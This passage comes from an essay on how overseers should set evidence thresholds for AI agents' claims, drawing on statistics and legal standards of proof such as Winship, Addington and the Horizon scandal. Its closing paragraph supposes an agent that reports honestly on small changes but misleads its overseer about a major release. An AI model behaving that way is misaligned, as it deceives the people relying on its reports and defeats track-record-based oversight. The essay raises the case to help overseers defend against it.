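A cap of 1% applies to each false claim separately. If the engineer receives 100 false claims and the errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the cap by the number of claims. To keep the chance of any false acceptance among 100 claims at 5% or less, the engineer would use a cap of 0.05% for each claim. This raises the threshold to 3.29 and lowers the share of true claims accepted from 64% to 10%.

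That is a serious drawback, and whether to accept it depends on how the harm adds up. If the 100 changes go out in a single release and any fault would take down the payments system, one false acceptance does nearly all the damage, so the engineer should control the chance of even one. If each faulty change does the same amount of harm independently of the others, ten false acceptances are ten times as bad as one, and a larger batch is no reason to require more evidence for each claim.

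A less severe correction limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted claims that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure ranks the claims by strength of evidence and finds the lowest threshold that keeps the estimated rate within the chosen limit. For example, if 40 of 100 claims clear a threshold that only two would clear if all 100 were false, then at most about 5% of the accepted claims should be false. The guarantee holds if the claims' errors are independent or correlated in certain ways.

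Under this limit, the threshold depends on what share of the batch is true. If the engineer knew that half the claims were true, a threshold of about 1.9 would keep false claims to 5% of those accepted, while accepting 54% of the true claims. If one claim in ten were true, the threshold would need to be about 3.2, and only 11% of the true claims would pass. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) applies a false discovery limit to a stream of a language model's answers to trivia and reading questions.

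### Repeated attempts at one task

Coding agents often run the tests themselves and keep editing until the tests pass. The engineer sees one claim, but the agent may have made dozens of attempts. If the agent can't solve the problem, and each faulty attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes within 100 attempts is again 63%, even if the agent has no intent to deceive.

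Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how often this process ends with a correct answer. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. After up to N attempts,

chance of ending with a correct answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Suppose 10% of attempts are correct and the engineer uses the 1% cap, which accepts 37% of correct attempts. Allowing more attempts raises the chance of success towards a limit of a/s, which is 81%. The other 19% of the time, the process ends by accepting faulty code.

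Real tasks also vary in difficulty, so a task that has already taken many attempts is probably a hard one, where a pass is less trustworthy. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on short programming problems. They gave a model 1 point for correct code and deducted points for faulty code that passed the basic tests. Even with no deduction for extra attempts, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero when the deduction for faulty code was larger than the reward for correct code. Those models are now old, but the calculation applies to any agent whose tests sometimes pass bad code. Developers who collect training examples have the same problem. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that more attempts at a problem make it more likely that some answer, right or wrong, passes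 the checker and enters the training data.

The engineer can divide the cap by the number of attempts, as with multiple claims. Dividing 5% among ten attempts leaves 0.5% for each, and at that cap the engineer accepts 28% of sound attempts instead of 64%. But the engineer has to know how many attempts there were, so the log of failed attempts is part of the evidence. A final set of tests that the agent has never run avoids the problem, as long as the agent can't keep retrying those too.

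*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking one answer several times from trying several answers, and its reliability theorem covers only independent checks of the same answer. If three independent checkers each accept 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a majority vote accepts 97% of the true claims and 3% of the false ones.

AI judges' errors are often far from independent, though. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote makes accepted answers less reliable if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. In Iyengar's data, this happened on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions, so an overseer should measure the effect before paying for more judges.

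### Learning the threshold from examples

The calculations so far assumed that the engineer knew how false claims score. In practice, the engineer has to estimate this from past claims that turned out to be false. Methods that do this while keeping the rate of false acceptance within the cap are called *Neyman-Pearson classification*.

Setting the threshold so that 5% of the known false claims pass can produce a real false acceptance rate above 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this method in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 cases each, with the same two bell curves as in the table. The real rate was above 5% in about half of the data sets. A sample of false claims may happen to score lower than usual, and a threshold fitted to it will then be too low.

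Their correction adds a safety margin. The engineer chooses a tolerance δ for the chance that the real rate of false acceptance exceeds the maximum, α. The engineer then sorts the scores of n false claims that were not used to build the score, and uses the binomial distribution to decide how many may lie above the threshold. With α and δ both at 5%, the rule allows 16 out of 500 (5% would be 25), and it allows one out of 100. With 59 claims it allows none, so the threshold is the highest score among them. Fewer than 59 are not enough, because if the real rate is 5%, the chance that all n false claims score below the threshold is 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59.

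This margin leads the engineer to reject more true claims. With the bell curves above, the engineer would typically accept about 39% of true claims with 59 examples of false claims and 57% with 500, compared with 64% if the curve for false claims were known exactly. A stricter cap of 1% needs at least 299 known false claims, and a 0.1% cap needs at least 2,995. The river-temperature system in the previous section had about 98 errors to learn from, enough for a 5% cap but not for a 1% one. Collecting enough false claims is harder when the agent is reliable, because it makes few of them.

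An AI judge can label far more examples than people can, but its mistakes must be corrected for. Feng and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates from a small set of human labels. Suppose the maximum acceptable failure rate is 25%, and the judge flags 90% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. It would flag 30% of the answers from a model that fails exactly 25% of the time. With 10,000 judged answers and perfectly known error rates, a model qualifies for certification under their formula if the judge flags fewer than about 29% of its answers, which keeps the risk of wrongly certifying it to 5%. If the error rates come from 100 human-labeled answers, 25 of them bad, the limit drops to about 25%. The limit is lower almost entirely because the human sample is small, so more human labels would help much more than more judged answers.

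### When new claims differ from the old ones

The guarantee assumes that future false claims look like those in the sample. A change in the base rate doesn't affect it, because α concerns only false claims, but it no longer holds if false claims become more convincing. Suppose a new version of the agent writes more polished reports, which raises the average score of its false claims from 0 to 1. With the threshold still at 1.64, the share of false claims accepted rises from 5% to 26%.

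A change in the mix of false claims can do the same. Suppose a tenth of false claims are subtle errors that pass 40% of the time, and the rest pass about 1% of the time. The overall rate is about 5%, but it would climb towards 40% if the agent moved to work where most errors are subtle. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) notes that a single threshold with an average guarantee can be too lax for hard prompts and too strict for easy ones. Its method adjusts the threshold to features of the prompt, which helps only with differences that those features capture.

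*Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine many old examples with a few new ones. A rule that meets the cap on old data may exceed it on new data, so the procedure uses the new examples to work out how strict the rule must be on the old ones. If the old data are irrelevant, the procedure does about as well as using the new examples alone. The engineer still needs some labelled false claims from the new agent, and there may be none in the first weeks after an update.

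*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines a moving confidence threshold with continual spot-checks. An expert reviews every decision that scores below the threshold and a random share of those above it. Each error found below the threshold lowers it, and each error found in a spot-check raises it. With a 5% cap and a 10% spot-check rate, the increase is 170 times as large as the decrease, partly because each error found in a spot-check stands for about ten that a full audit would have found.

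This method caps the share of the AI system's errors that nobody audits, without assuming anything about the claims, which may even change in response to earlier audits. The guarantee assumes that the expert catches every error in the decisions they see, and it applies only to the average over a long run. With a spot-check rate of 0.1 and a step size of 0.1 for the threshold, the gap between the actual rate and the cap is at most 20 divided by the expected number of errors. The rate is guaranteed to be within two percentage points of the cap only after about 1,000 expected errors, which is too late if a single error could bankrupt the company.

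## How courts set standards of proof

Judges seldom find out later whether a verdict was right, so nobody can measure how often a court accepts false claims and hold that rate to a limit such as 5%. Lawmakers and judges instead specify how convinced the person deciding the case has to be.

Suppose a customer sues the payments company for a $400 refund that never arrived, and the company produces its AI agent's log, which lists the refund as sent. *Admissibility* is whether the judge or jury may consider the log. The *burden of proof* determines who loses if the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and here it falls on the customer, who brought the claim. The *standard of proof* is how convincing the customer's case must be, which in an ordinary civil suit means more likely true than not.

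Admissibility is easy to confuse with proof, partly because it has a standard of its own. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), a party offering evidence in US federal court must generally show that the evidence more likely than not meets the requirements for admission. The same standard applies in criminal trials, so a judge can admit a forensic result that only just meets it, but the jury must be far surer of guilt before convicting. Many courts had been leaving the reliability of expert testimony to the jury when the judge should have ruled on it first, so rulemakers amended the rule on experts in 2023.

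### Winship and the two kinds of error

The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970) concerned a 12-year-old boy accused of stealing $112 from a woman's pocketbook. New York law let judges decide juvenile cases on a *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning that the charge was more likely true than not. The boy's lawyer objected that the evidence didn't meet the criminal standard of *proof beyond a reasonable doubt*. The judge agreed but replied, "Our statute says a preponderance and a preponderance it is." The boy went to a training school for 18 months, a term the court could extend until he turned 18. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt for a child charged with a crime, as it does for an adult.

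Justice Harlan agreed with the result and wrote separately to explain what a standard of proof is for. He argued that nobody in a courtroom can know for certain what happened, so a standard of proof sets how confident the judge or jury must be before finding that something did. Whatever the standard, some verdicts will be wrong. Lowering it for criminal trials would free fewer guilty people and convict more innocent ones, so the choice should reflect how bad each error is. Harlan thought a mistake in a suit over money was equally serious whichever side it favoured, which makes "more likely than not" the natural standard. He thought it far worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

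This is the cost rule from earlier, with convicting an innocent person as the false acceptance. Harlan cited the Kaplan article that the rule comes from, but he did not put numbers on the standards and called the usual phrases "quantitatively imprecise".

Harlan also warned against the common mistake of reading the preponderance standard as a comparison of how much evidence each side has produced. Under the standard, the judge or jury decides what most probably happened. If a coding agent submits twelve passing tests and a colleague submits one failing test, the failing test might still be enough to show that the code is broken.

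The majority opinion gave a reason for the criminal standard beyond the harm to the defendant. If people were unsure whether courts were condemning the innocent, the criminal law would lose its moral force, and everyone would have less confidence in going about their lives. An overseer can count this loss of trust among the harms of a false acceptance, since one bad release may lead customers to distrust every later one.

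Justice Black dissented, objecting that the reasonable-doubt standard appears nowhere in the Constitution. A later section covers who should have the authority to set such standards for AI systems.

### The middle standard

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Addington v. Texas* (1979), Chief Justice Burger wrote that a standard of proof serves "to allocate the risk of error between the litigants". He described three standards. The last column of the table below adds the cost ratio each would imply under the cost rule. The 75% and 91% are illustrations, since courts have not fixed a number for either standard.

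| Standard | Typical use | Who bears the risk of error | Implied C_FA/C_FR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Disputes over money | Both sides, about equally | 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Fraud, deportation, loss of citizenship | Mostly the side making the allegation | 3, if it means 75% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Crime | Almost entirely the state | 10, if it means 91% |

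Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He conceded that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was dangerous, and argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. In Addington v. Texas (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court instead required clear and convincing evidence, the standard between a preponderance of the evidence and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. It considered a preponderance too weak because a wrongly committed person stands to lose much more than the state does from a wrongful release.

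The Court's reasons for not going as high as the criminal standard correspond fairly directly to the harm each kind of error does. The Court thought a wrongful commitment was easier to correct than a wrongful conviction, because doctors keep observing the patient and family and friends stay concerned. That makes a false acceptance less harmful, as a quick way to undo a release does for the engineer. Failing to commit someone who is seriously ill also harms that person, who goes without treatment, so a false rejection is more harmful than in a criminal trial.

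The Court also argued that psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain to meet the criminal standard, so that standard might shut out many patients in desperate need of care. A high standard does have drastic effects when the evidence is weak. Suppose half of all petitions for commitment are justified, and a court grants those with a probability above 10/11 of being justified. It would grant 77% of the justified petitions if the evidence had a d′ of 3, but under 4% if the d′ were 1.

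However, weak evidence doesn't by itself justify a lower threshold. If a wrongful commitment really were ten times as bad as a wrongful release, turning down 96% of the justified petitions would still be the least harmful policy available with that evidence. The argument for a lower threshold also depends on the Court's other premise, that leaving an ill person untreated is a serious harm. Similarly, if nobody can yet prove an AI model safe to a demanding standard, that is a reason to look for better evidence. To justify a lower standard, the developer has to show that holding the model back does more harm than the standard assumes.

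The Court acknowledged that it knew little about the standards' effects. It had found no directly relevant studies of how jurors understand the standards, and it suspected that jurors understood the middle one least. It still thought the choice of standard mattered, partly because a demanding standard impresses on jurors how serious the decision is. The section on how the threshold changes what gets claimed discusses Kaplow's more basic objection to setting standards this way.

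### Blackstone's ratio

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is a 10/11 probability of guilt, the same as for the juror in Ligertwood's example.

People also read the ratio as a count, meaning that a good system makes ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. On that reading, the ratio determines a threshold only once we know how many defendants are guilty and how good the evidence is. The table uses the earlier bell-curve model, with guilty defendants in place of true claims.

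| Share of defendants who are guilty | d′ | Threshold that gives ten wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction | Wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction if the threshold is 10/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 2 | 91% | 11 |
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 82% | 36 |
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 66% | 172 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 73% | 380 |
| 1 in 2 | 4 | 87% | 15 |

The third row shows why a target of ten wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction would be odd. When only one defendant in ten is guilty, there are few guilty people to acquit by mistake, so a court could lower the ratio to that target only by convicting more readily. This would raise wrongful convictions from about 0.5 to 6.7 per 1,000 defendants.

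Treating ten as a minimum avoids that result but creates another problem. A court that wrongly convicts 20 people and wrongly acquits 100 could reach ten to one by freeing another 100 guilty people at random, which would help none of the innocent. The relative-cost reading avoids both problems and is the one that fits Harlan's argument. So if the release engineer has held back ten sound changes for every faulty one released, the engineer can't judge from that ratio alone whether the threshold is too high or too low.

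### Who loses when nobody can prove the point

The burden of proof matters more when the standard is higher. Suppose the agent and the reviewer again disagree about a patch, and the engineer believes it is 60% likely to be safe. Under a preponderance standard, the agent wins whichever side has the burden. Under a 91% standard, the side with the burden loses, as it does whenever the probability that the patch is safe is between 9% and 91%.

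A *presumption* shifts the burden of proof on a particular point. In England and Wales, a presumption about computers contributed to one of the worst miscarriages of justice in the country's history. According to Computer Weekly, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer had been operating properly before a court could rely on its output. Harris (2025), writing for a criminal defence law firm, says that a common-law presumption that the computer was operating correctly replaced this requirement in 2000. The other side can rebut this presumption. EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses, notes that if someone shows the software may have been faulty, the burden shifts to the party relying on the evidence.

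Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, reported false shortfalls in branch accounts. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches, as Dillon recounts in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*. The prosecution still had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, but the presumption that the computer was right let it treat the missing money as a fact unless the defendant could point to a fault in the software. Sub-postmasters were badly placed to find one because the Post Office and its supplier had the technical records.

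If the software's report is the only evidence that money is missing, a jury can't reasonably be surer of the theft than it is of the report. A computer that generally works properly can still produce many false reports of wrongdoing. Suppose 1% of 10,000 branches have a thief, and the software detects every real shortfall but also falsely reports one at 1% of honest branches. Its results are correct for 99% of branches, but it reports 100 real shortfalls and 99 false ones, so about half of the people it implicates are innocent.

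The English rule placed the burden of proof on the side with less access to the evidence, whereas Scenario A in the US guidance on radioactive materials places it on the side with more access, the party seeking release. Applied to an AI agent's log, Scenario A's approach would require whoever runs the agent to show that the log is accurate.

In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Ministry of Justice asked for views on replacing the presumption that computers work correctly, and the justice minister, Sarah Sackman, warned against "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence. But the ministry pointed out that many fraud cases involve thousands of digital documents, and that making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow trials down. It therefore wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not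 evidence that a device merely records, such as a text message on a phone. The presumption was still in force when the consultation closed in April 2025, and it is unclear whether the government has changed the law since.

### Proposed Rule 707

American rulemakers have tried to deal with machine output through admissibility rules. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and use reliable methods that are reliably applied to the case. If an expert relies on an AI system, the judge can examine that reliance under the same rule. But Furman's report describes a gap when no expert testifies. A witness who only pressed the button might present a facial recognition match without knowing how the system works.

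Proposed Rule 707 would have held "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to the Rule 702 requirements, according to the original text quoted in *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (Zierman, 2026). Public comments were mixed. According to Furman, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. A few commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, and most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

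Commenters also disagreed about how to show that an AI system is reliable. Some wanted an expert in every case. Others argued that unbiased validation tests could be enough, which would let a court rely on a system with a known error rate even if nobody can fully explain it. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule so that the party offering AI evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though judges could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The redraft also requires reasonable notice to the other side and applies only to artificial intelligence.

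The committee did not recommend adopting this version, and the body above it sent the rule back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee has not formally abandoned the rule, but it scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

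*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises an article in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution. Bellin points out that no federal rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. If a person had told the officer the same thing, the rule against *hearsay* would generally keep it out, because witnesses usually can't repeat what someone else said to prove that it is true. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems and use the existing hearsay rules to decide which to admit.

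The committee thought the hearsay rule probably did not apply, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the original speaker and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But that argument is about the current rule, which Bellin wants to change. If nobody can test a statement by questioning its source, that seems like a good reason to be wary of letting a witness repeat it.

The case for excluding evidence is that people and AI systems don't always weigh it correctly. Someone who weighed every item correctly would never do worse by seeing more. In Chen and colleagues' study, longer accounts made some AI overseers more suspicious but no more discerning, so those overseers would have lost little if the accounts had been left out.

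Requiring that a method be applied reliably to the particular case is also useful outside court. The outdated health check in Yang and colleagues' study would have failed this requirement, no matter how sound the check itself was.

### What an overseer can borrow

An overseer of AI systems could easily adopt the law's graded standards. For example, an engineer might require a preponderance of the evidence for a change that goes to 1% of customers and is easy to undo, clear and convincing evidence for a full release, and something like the criminal standard before letting an agent permanently delete payment records. Three fixed levels are cruder than a threshold calculated for each claim, but they are quicker to apply. If the company writes them down in advance, someone with a deadline will also find it harder to argue that a particular release needs less proof.

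The company should also write down what happens by default when the evidence is inconclusive, because otherwise the outcome may depend on who is on duty. A routine patch would usually wait. If the system warns that refunds are going to the wrong accounts, the company might pause refunds until someone can show that they are safe.

The criminal standard is strict largely because a defendant could lose their liberty and reputation. An AI agent has no comparable interest in having its patch accepted, so the engineer doesn't owe the agent a presumption in its favour. Wrongly rejecting the patch still harms customers and the company, but the cost rule already includes that harm.

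The situation is different when an AI system accuses a person. If the agent reports that a customer has committed refund fraud, and the company closes the account and calls the police, the customer is in much the same position as the sub-postmasters. The reasons for protecting people from false accusations apply whether the accuser is a human or a machine.

Courts can also spend more time on each case than an overseer of AI agents can spend on each claim. The jury trial in *Addington* took six days, while a company's agents may make thousands of claims in a single day. If the engineer accepted 1,000 claims a day that only just met the threshold of 10/11, about 91 of them would be false.

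On the other hand, an overseer with that many claims can test whether stated probabilities are accurate, which a court can't. Harlan quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore's remark that nobody had yet found a way to measure how strongly a person believes something. The engineer can take a random sample of claims rated 91% likely and check whether about 91% of them are true. This makes it practical to state the threshold as a number, although the next section covers whether a high probability is always enough.

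The engineer can also look for patterns across claims. A criminal court generally tries one defendant at a time, and a shortfall at a single branch looks much the same whether the cause is theft or a software fault. Shortfalls at hundreds of branches, many run by people with no history of dishonesty, would have been strong evidence of a software fault. An overseer who reviews an AI model's claims only one at a time may similarly miss a fault that affects many of them.

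## Whether high probability is enough

A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers took cash and gave no receipts, so nobody can prove who bought a ticket. They pick one spectator at random and sue for the price of admission. The chance that this person got in without paying is 50.1%, yet few people would hold them liable. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published this case in 1977, and legal scholars call it the gatecrasher paradox. The argument runs as follows:

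1. A court should find against a defendant whenever the evidence makes the claim against them more likely true than false.
2. The evidence makes it 50.1% likely that this spectator did not pay.
3. The court should therefore find against this spectator.
4. But finding against this spectator would be wrong.

These statements can't all be true. Anyone who rejects the verdict against the spectator has to give up the rule or explain why the 50.1% doesn't satisfy it.

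Raising the threshold doesn't help. If 999 of the 1,000 had sneaked in, the probability would be 99.9%, but the organisers would have the same evidence against the one person who paid as against everybody else. The philosopher Martin Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* gives a criminal version. During a riot, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop whose till recorded only one sale. Joe is one of them, and the police know nothing else about him. He is 99% likely to be a thief, but convicting him on that basis seems wrong. A court might well convict him if a witness testified to seeing him steal a television and the police found it in his possession, even though the probability of guilt might then be lower than 99%, because the witness could be lying and someone could have planted the television.

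Real courts have reacted the same way. Smith describes a case in Massachusetts, where a bus forced a driver into a parked car in 1941. She didn't see whose bus it was, but only one company ran a line on that street. The state's highest court said the mathematical chances perhaps favoured her claim, but that this "was not enough".

If these verdicts are right, the expected-cost rule is incomplete, because it depends only on whether a claim is probable enough. The scholars who have proposed solutions had courts in mind, not AI systems, so the examples involving agents and patches extend their arguments and are not theirs.

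### Comparing rival explanations

Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, drops the rule that a plaintiff must show that their claim is more than 50% probable. On this account, a civil court compares the plaintiff's story with the defendant's and picks the more probable one. Courts treat the two sides as equals at the start, so Cheng sets the prior odds at 1 to 1, and the result depends entirely on the likelihood ratio. The ticket count would be the same whether or not the defendant paid, so the ratio is 1 and the organisers lose. They would lose even if 999 people had sneaked in. They would win if a witness testified to seeing the defendant climb over the wall, because that testimony is much more likely if the defendant climbed over than if they paid.

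The account also explains why courts that distrust bare statistics still rely on epidemiology. Studies are much more likely to find higher rates of illness among people exposed to a chemical if the chemical causes the illness than if it is harmless.

Starting every case at even odds means ignoring base rates, and Cheng concedes that this makes courts less accurate. In an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says the cab in a hit-and-run was blue. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a court that started from even odds would blame the blue company, although the probability that the cab was blue is only 41%. Fairness between litigants may justify ignoring base rates in court, but an engineer who ignored them would trust a careless agent's claims as much as a careful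 one's.

Pardo and Allen (2008), in *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation*, think explanations come first and probabilities second. Jurors ask which account best explains the evidence. An account is better if it is simple and consistent, explains many different facts and fits what the jurors already believe. In a civil case the side with the better explanation wins, and in a criminal case the jury should acquit if any plausible explanation leaves the defendant innocent. If the evidence is too thin to tell the explanations apart, as seems true in the gatecrasher case, the side with the burden of proof loses.

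This theory, called *relative plausibility*, fits research showing that jurors build stories from the evidence. It also gives guidance when nobody has a formula for the probability. Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and Probability in Juridical Proof*, thinks probability remains the standard of rationality but agrees that the criteria for a good explanation are easier to use.

Schwartz and Sober, in *What is Relative Plausibility?*, object that the theory never makes clear how plausibility differs from probability. On one reading, plausibility is probability without the 50% threshold, so a plaintiff whose story is 40% likely would beat a defendant whose story is 20% likely. They ask why that is better than requiring the plaintiff's claim to be probably true. Di Bello points out that if the remaining possibilities are still open, the plaintiff's story is 60% likely to be false, so a ruling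 for the defendant would be more accurate.

An engineer could easily accept the better of two explanations even though it is probably wrong. Suppose a test of the refund code fails, and the agent blames an unreliable server. The only other explanation anyone has suggested is a bug in the patch. If the server explanation is 40% likely and the bug 20%, the agent has the better explanation, but it still has a 60% chance of being wrong. The criteria for judging explanations are still useful for estimating these probabilities. For example, a server fault is a poor explanation if only the refund tests failed and everything else on the same server passed.

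### Evidence that depends on the truth

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) starts with a lottery. Someone whose ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning doesn't know from the odds alone that it has lost, even after the draw, but would know after reading the winning numbers in a newspaper, even if the chance of a misprint left the ticket with the same one-in-a-million chance. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, but the odds would have been the same.

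They call a belief *sensitive* if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. (This differs from d′, the measure of sensitivity in signal detection theory.) A finding based on a reliable witness is sensitive, but one based on the ticket count is not, because the court would have made that finding even if this spectator had paid.

Enoch and colleagues think courts should care about sensitivity because of its effect on incentives, not for its own sake. Suppose John is outside the stadium deciding whether to buy a ticket, and 98% of the crowd has sneaked in. If the court relies on that figure, it will find against him whether or not he buys one, so he may as well not buy it. If the court relies on evidence that depends on what he does, he has a reason to pay.

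Smith replies that sensitivity doesn't correctly separate evidence that can support a conviction from evidence that can't. Suppose Joe stole the television on impulse. If he hadn't stolen it, he would have left with nothing, and there would be no evidence that he walked out with a television. That evidence is sensitive to his guilt, but it isn't enough to convict him. A witness who would have blamed Joe regardless gives insensitive testimony, yet a court may rely on it if it has no reason to doubt the witness. Smith objects more fundamentally that a court often can't tell whether evidence is sensitive without first deciding whether the defendant is guilty. Enoch and colleagues accept that bad testimony can be insensitive, but they maintain that even good statistical evidence is insensitive.

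An engineer can get around the deeper complaint by planting faults in old patches and counting how often a test catches them. The engineer can then tell whether the test would probably have failed on an unsafe patch, before knowing whether the latest patch is safe.

Smith's own proposal is *normic support*. Evidence normically supports a claim if, given that evidence, the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. If a witness says that Joe stole a television but he didn't, there must be some explanation, such as a lie or a hallucination. If Joe is the one customer who paid, that needs no explanation, because one of the customers had to be. A court can judge this from the evidence in front of it. Smith would require normic support in addition to a high probability, which could only make convictions harder.

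Requiring normic support would block some convictions that courts now allow. Police sometimes find a suspect only by running DNA from a crime scene through a database, and a few courts have convicted on little more than the match. An innocent person could match by chance, and the coincidence would need no further explanation, so the match lacks normic support however small that chance is. Smith leaves open whether this counts against the convictions or against the requirement, and does not explain why the law should care about normic support. Enoch and colleagues question why it should, pointing out that a mistake that needs no explanation does as much harm as one that does.

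For an engineer, though, a mistake that needs explaining is often easier to prevent next time. If a patch passes its tests and still breaks refunds, somebody can find out that the tests didn't cover partial refunds and add one that does. An engineer who accepted the patch because 99% of the agent's patches are sound may learn only that this patch was in the unsound 1%.

### The case for probability alone

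Perhaps the spectator should lose. Enoch and colleagues report that the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman was sympathetic to this view and blamed the contrary intuition on cognitive biases. Witnesses make mistakes too. If a witness who is right 70% of the time says that a bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, a court runs the same 30% risk of error by believing the witness as it would by relying on the company's 70% share of the buses. The philosopher Lewis Ross adds that nobody has clearly stated what makes evidence "statistical".

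The best argument that high probability is enough comes from Enoch and colleagues, even though they defend treating statistics with more suspicion. They ask which of two criminal justice systems a parent would choose for their children. One convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge, while the other also accepts statistics and convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the less accurate system would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge.

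But anyone who accepts the verdict against one spectator has to accept it against all 1,000. The organisers could sue them one at a time and win every case. The court would be right 50.1% of the time, but it would also find against all 499 people who had bought tickets and make them pay again. Future spectators would then have no reason to buy tickets.

That objection is strongest when a verdict harms a person who could have avoided it only if the court had looked at what they did. It doesn't apply to a patch, which can't be wronged. Enoch and colleagues agree that it is rational to avoid sandwiches from a deli with a poor record, even without evidence about today's sandwiches. Most of the engineer's decisions are more like choosing a deli than trying a defendant, so a high enough probability is sufficient if it is accurate. But a 99% rate of fraud among accounts with the same pattern of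 refunds isn't sufficient for accusing a customer of fraud, because that customer is in Joe's position.

### A track record or a test

Suppose one agent has been right in 99% of its past claims but offers no specific evidence that its latest patch is safe. A second agent has been right only 90% of the time, but its patch has passed a test that safe patches always pass and unsafe ones pass one time in eleven. The test raises the odds that the second patch is safe from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1, so both patches are 99% likely to be safe. If a faulty release costs $90,000, accepting either patch has an expected cost of $900. If the figures are reliable and the engineer is making only one decision, there is no reason to prefer either patch.

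The legal theories do distinguish them. The first agent's record would be the same if this patch were unsafe, so its likelihood ratio is 1 on Cheng's account, and it is neither sensitive nor normically supportive. The test has a ratio of 11, and an unsafe patch would probably have failed it. The table shows the effect of this difference over 1,000 claims from each agent.

| | 99% record, no test | 90% record and a test |
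|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 990 of 990 | 900 of 900 |
| False claims accepted | 10 of 10 | 9 of 100 |
| Share of accepted claims that are false | 1% | 1% |
| The same share if only half of the claims were true | 50% | 8% |

An engineer who relies on the first agent's record accepts every false claim it makes, so the results are good only because the agent makes few false claims. If both agents moved to unfamiliar work where half of their patches were unsafe, half of the first agent's accepted patches would be unsafe, compared with 8% of the second's. The 8% figure assumes the test works as well on the new tasks as on the old ones, which the engineer would have to check.

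A record should therefore count most when the new task is like the old ones and somebody independently checked the old claims. An overall accuracy figure can hide a weakness. If an agent was right in 990 of 1,000 cases, but all ten errors were among the 20 that involved payments, it was right in only half of the payment cases. Short records are also weak evidence. An agent that is wrong 4.7% of the time still has about a 5% chance of making at most one error in 100 claims.

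The hardest case is an AI system that can behave differently when the stakes are high. An agent might report honestly on small changes and mislead the engineer only about a major release. After 1,000 small changes, its record would look the same as that of an agent that is always honest. The record therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two, and another 1,000 small changes wouldn't help. The engineer needs past cases that the agent couldn't have told apart from the major release, or a test of the release that the agent can't influence.

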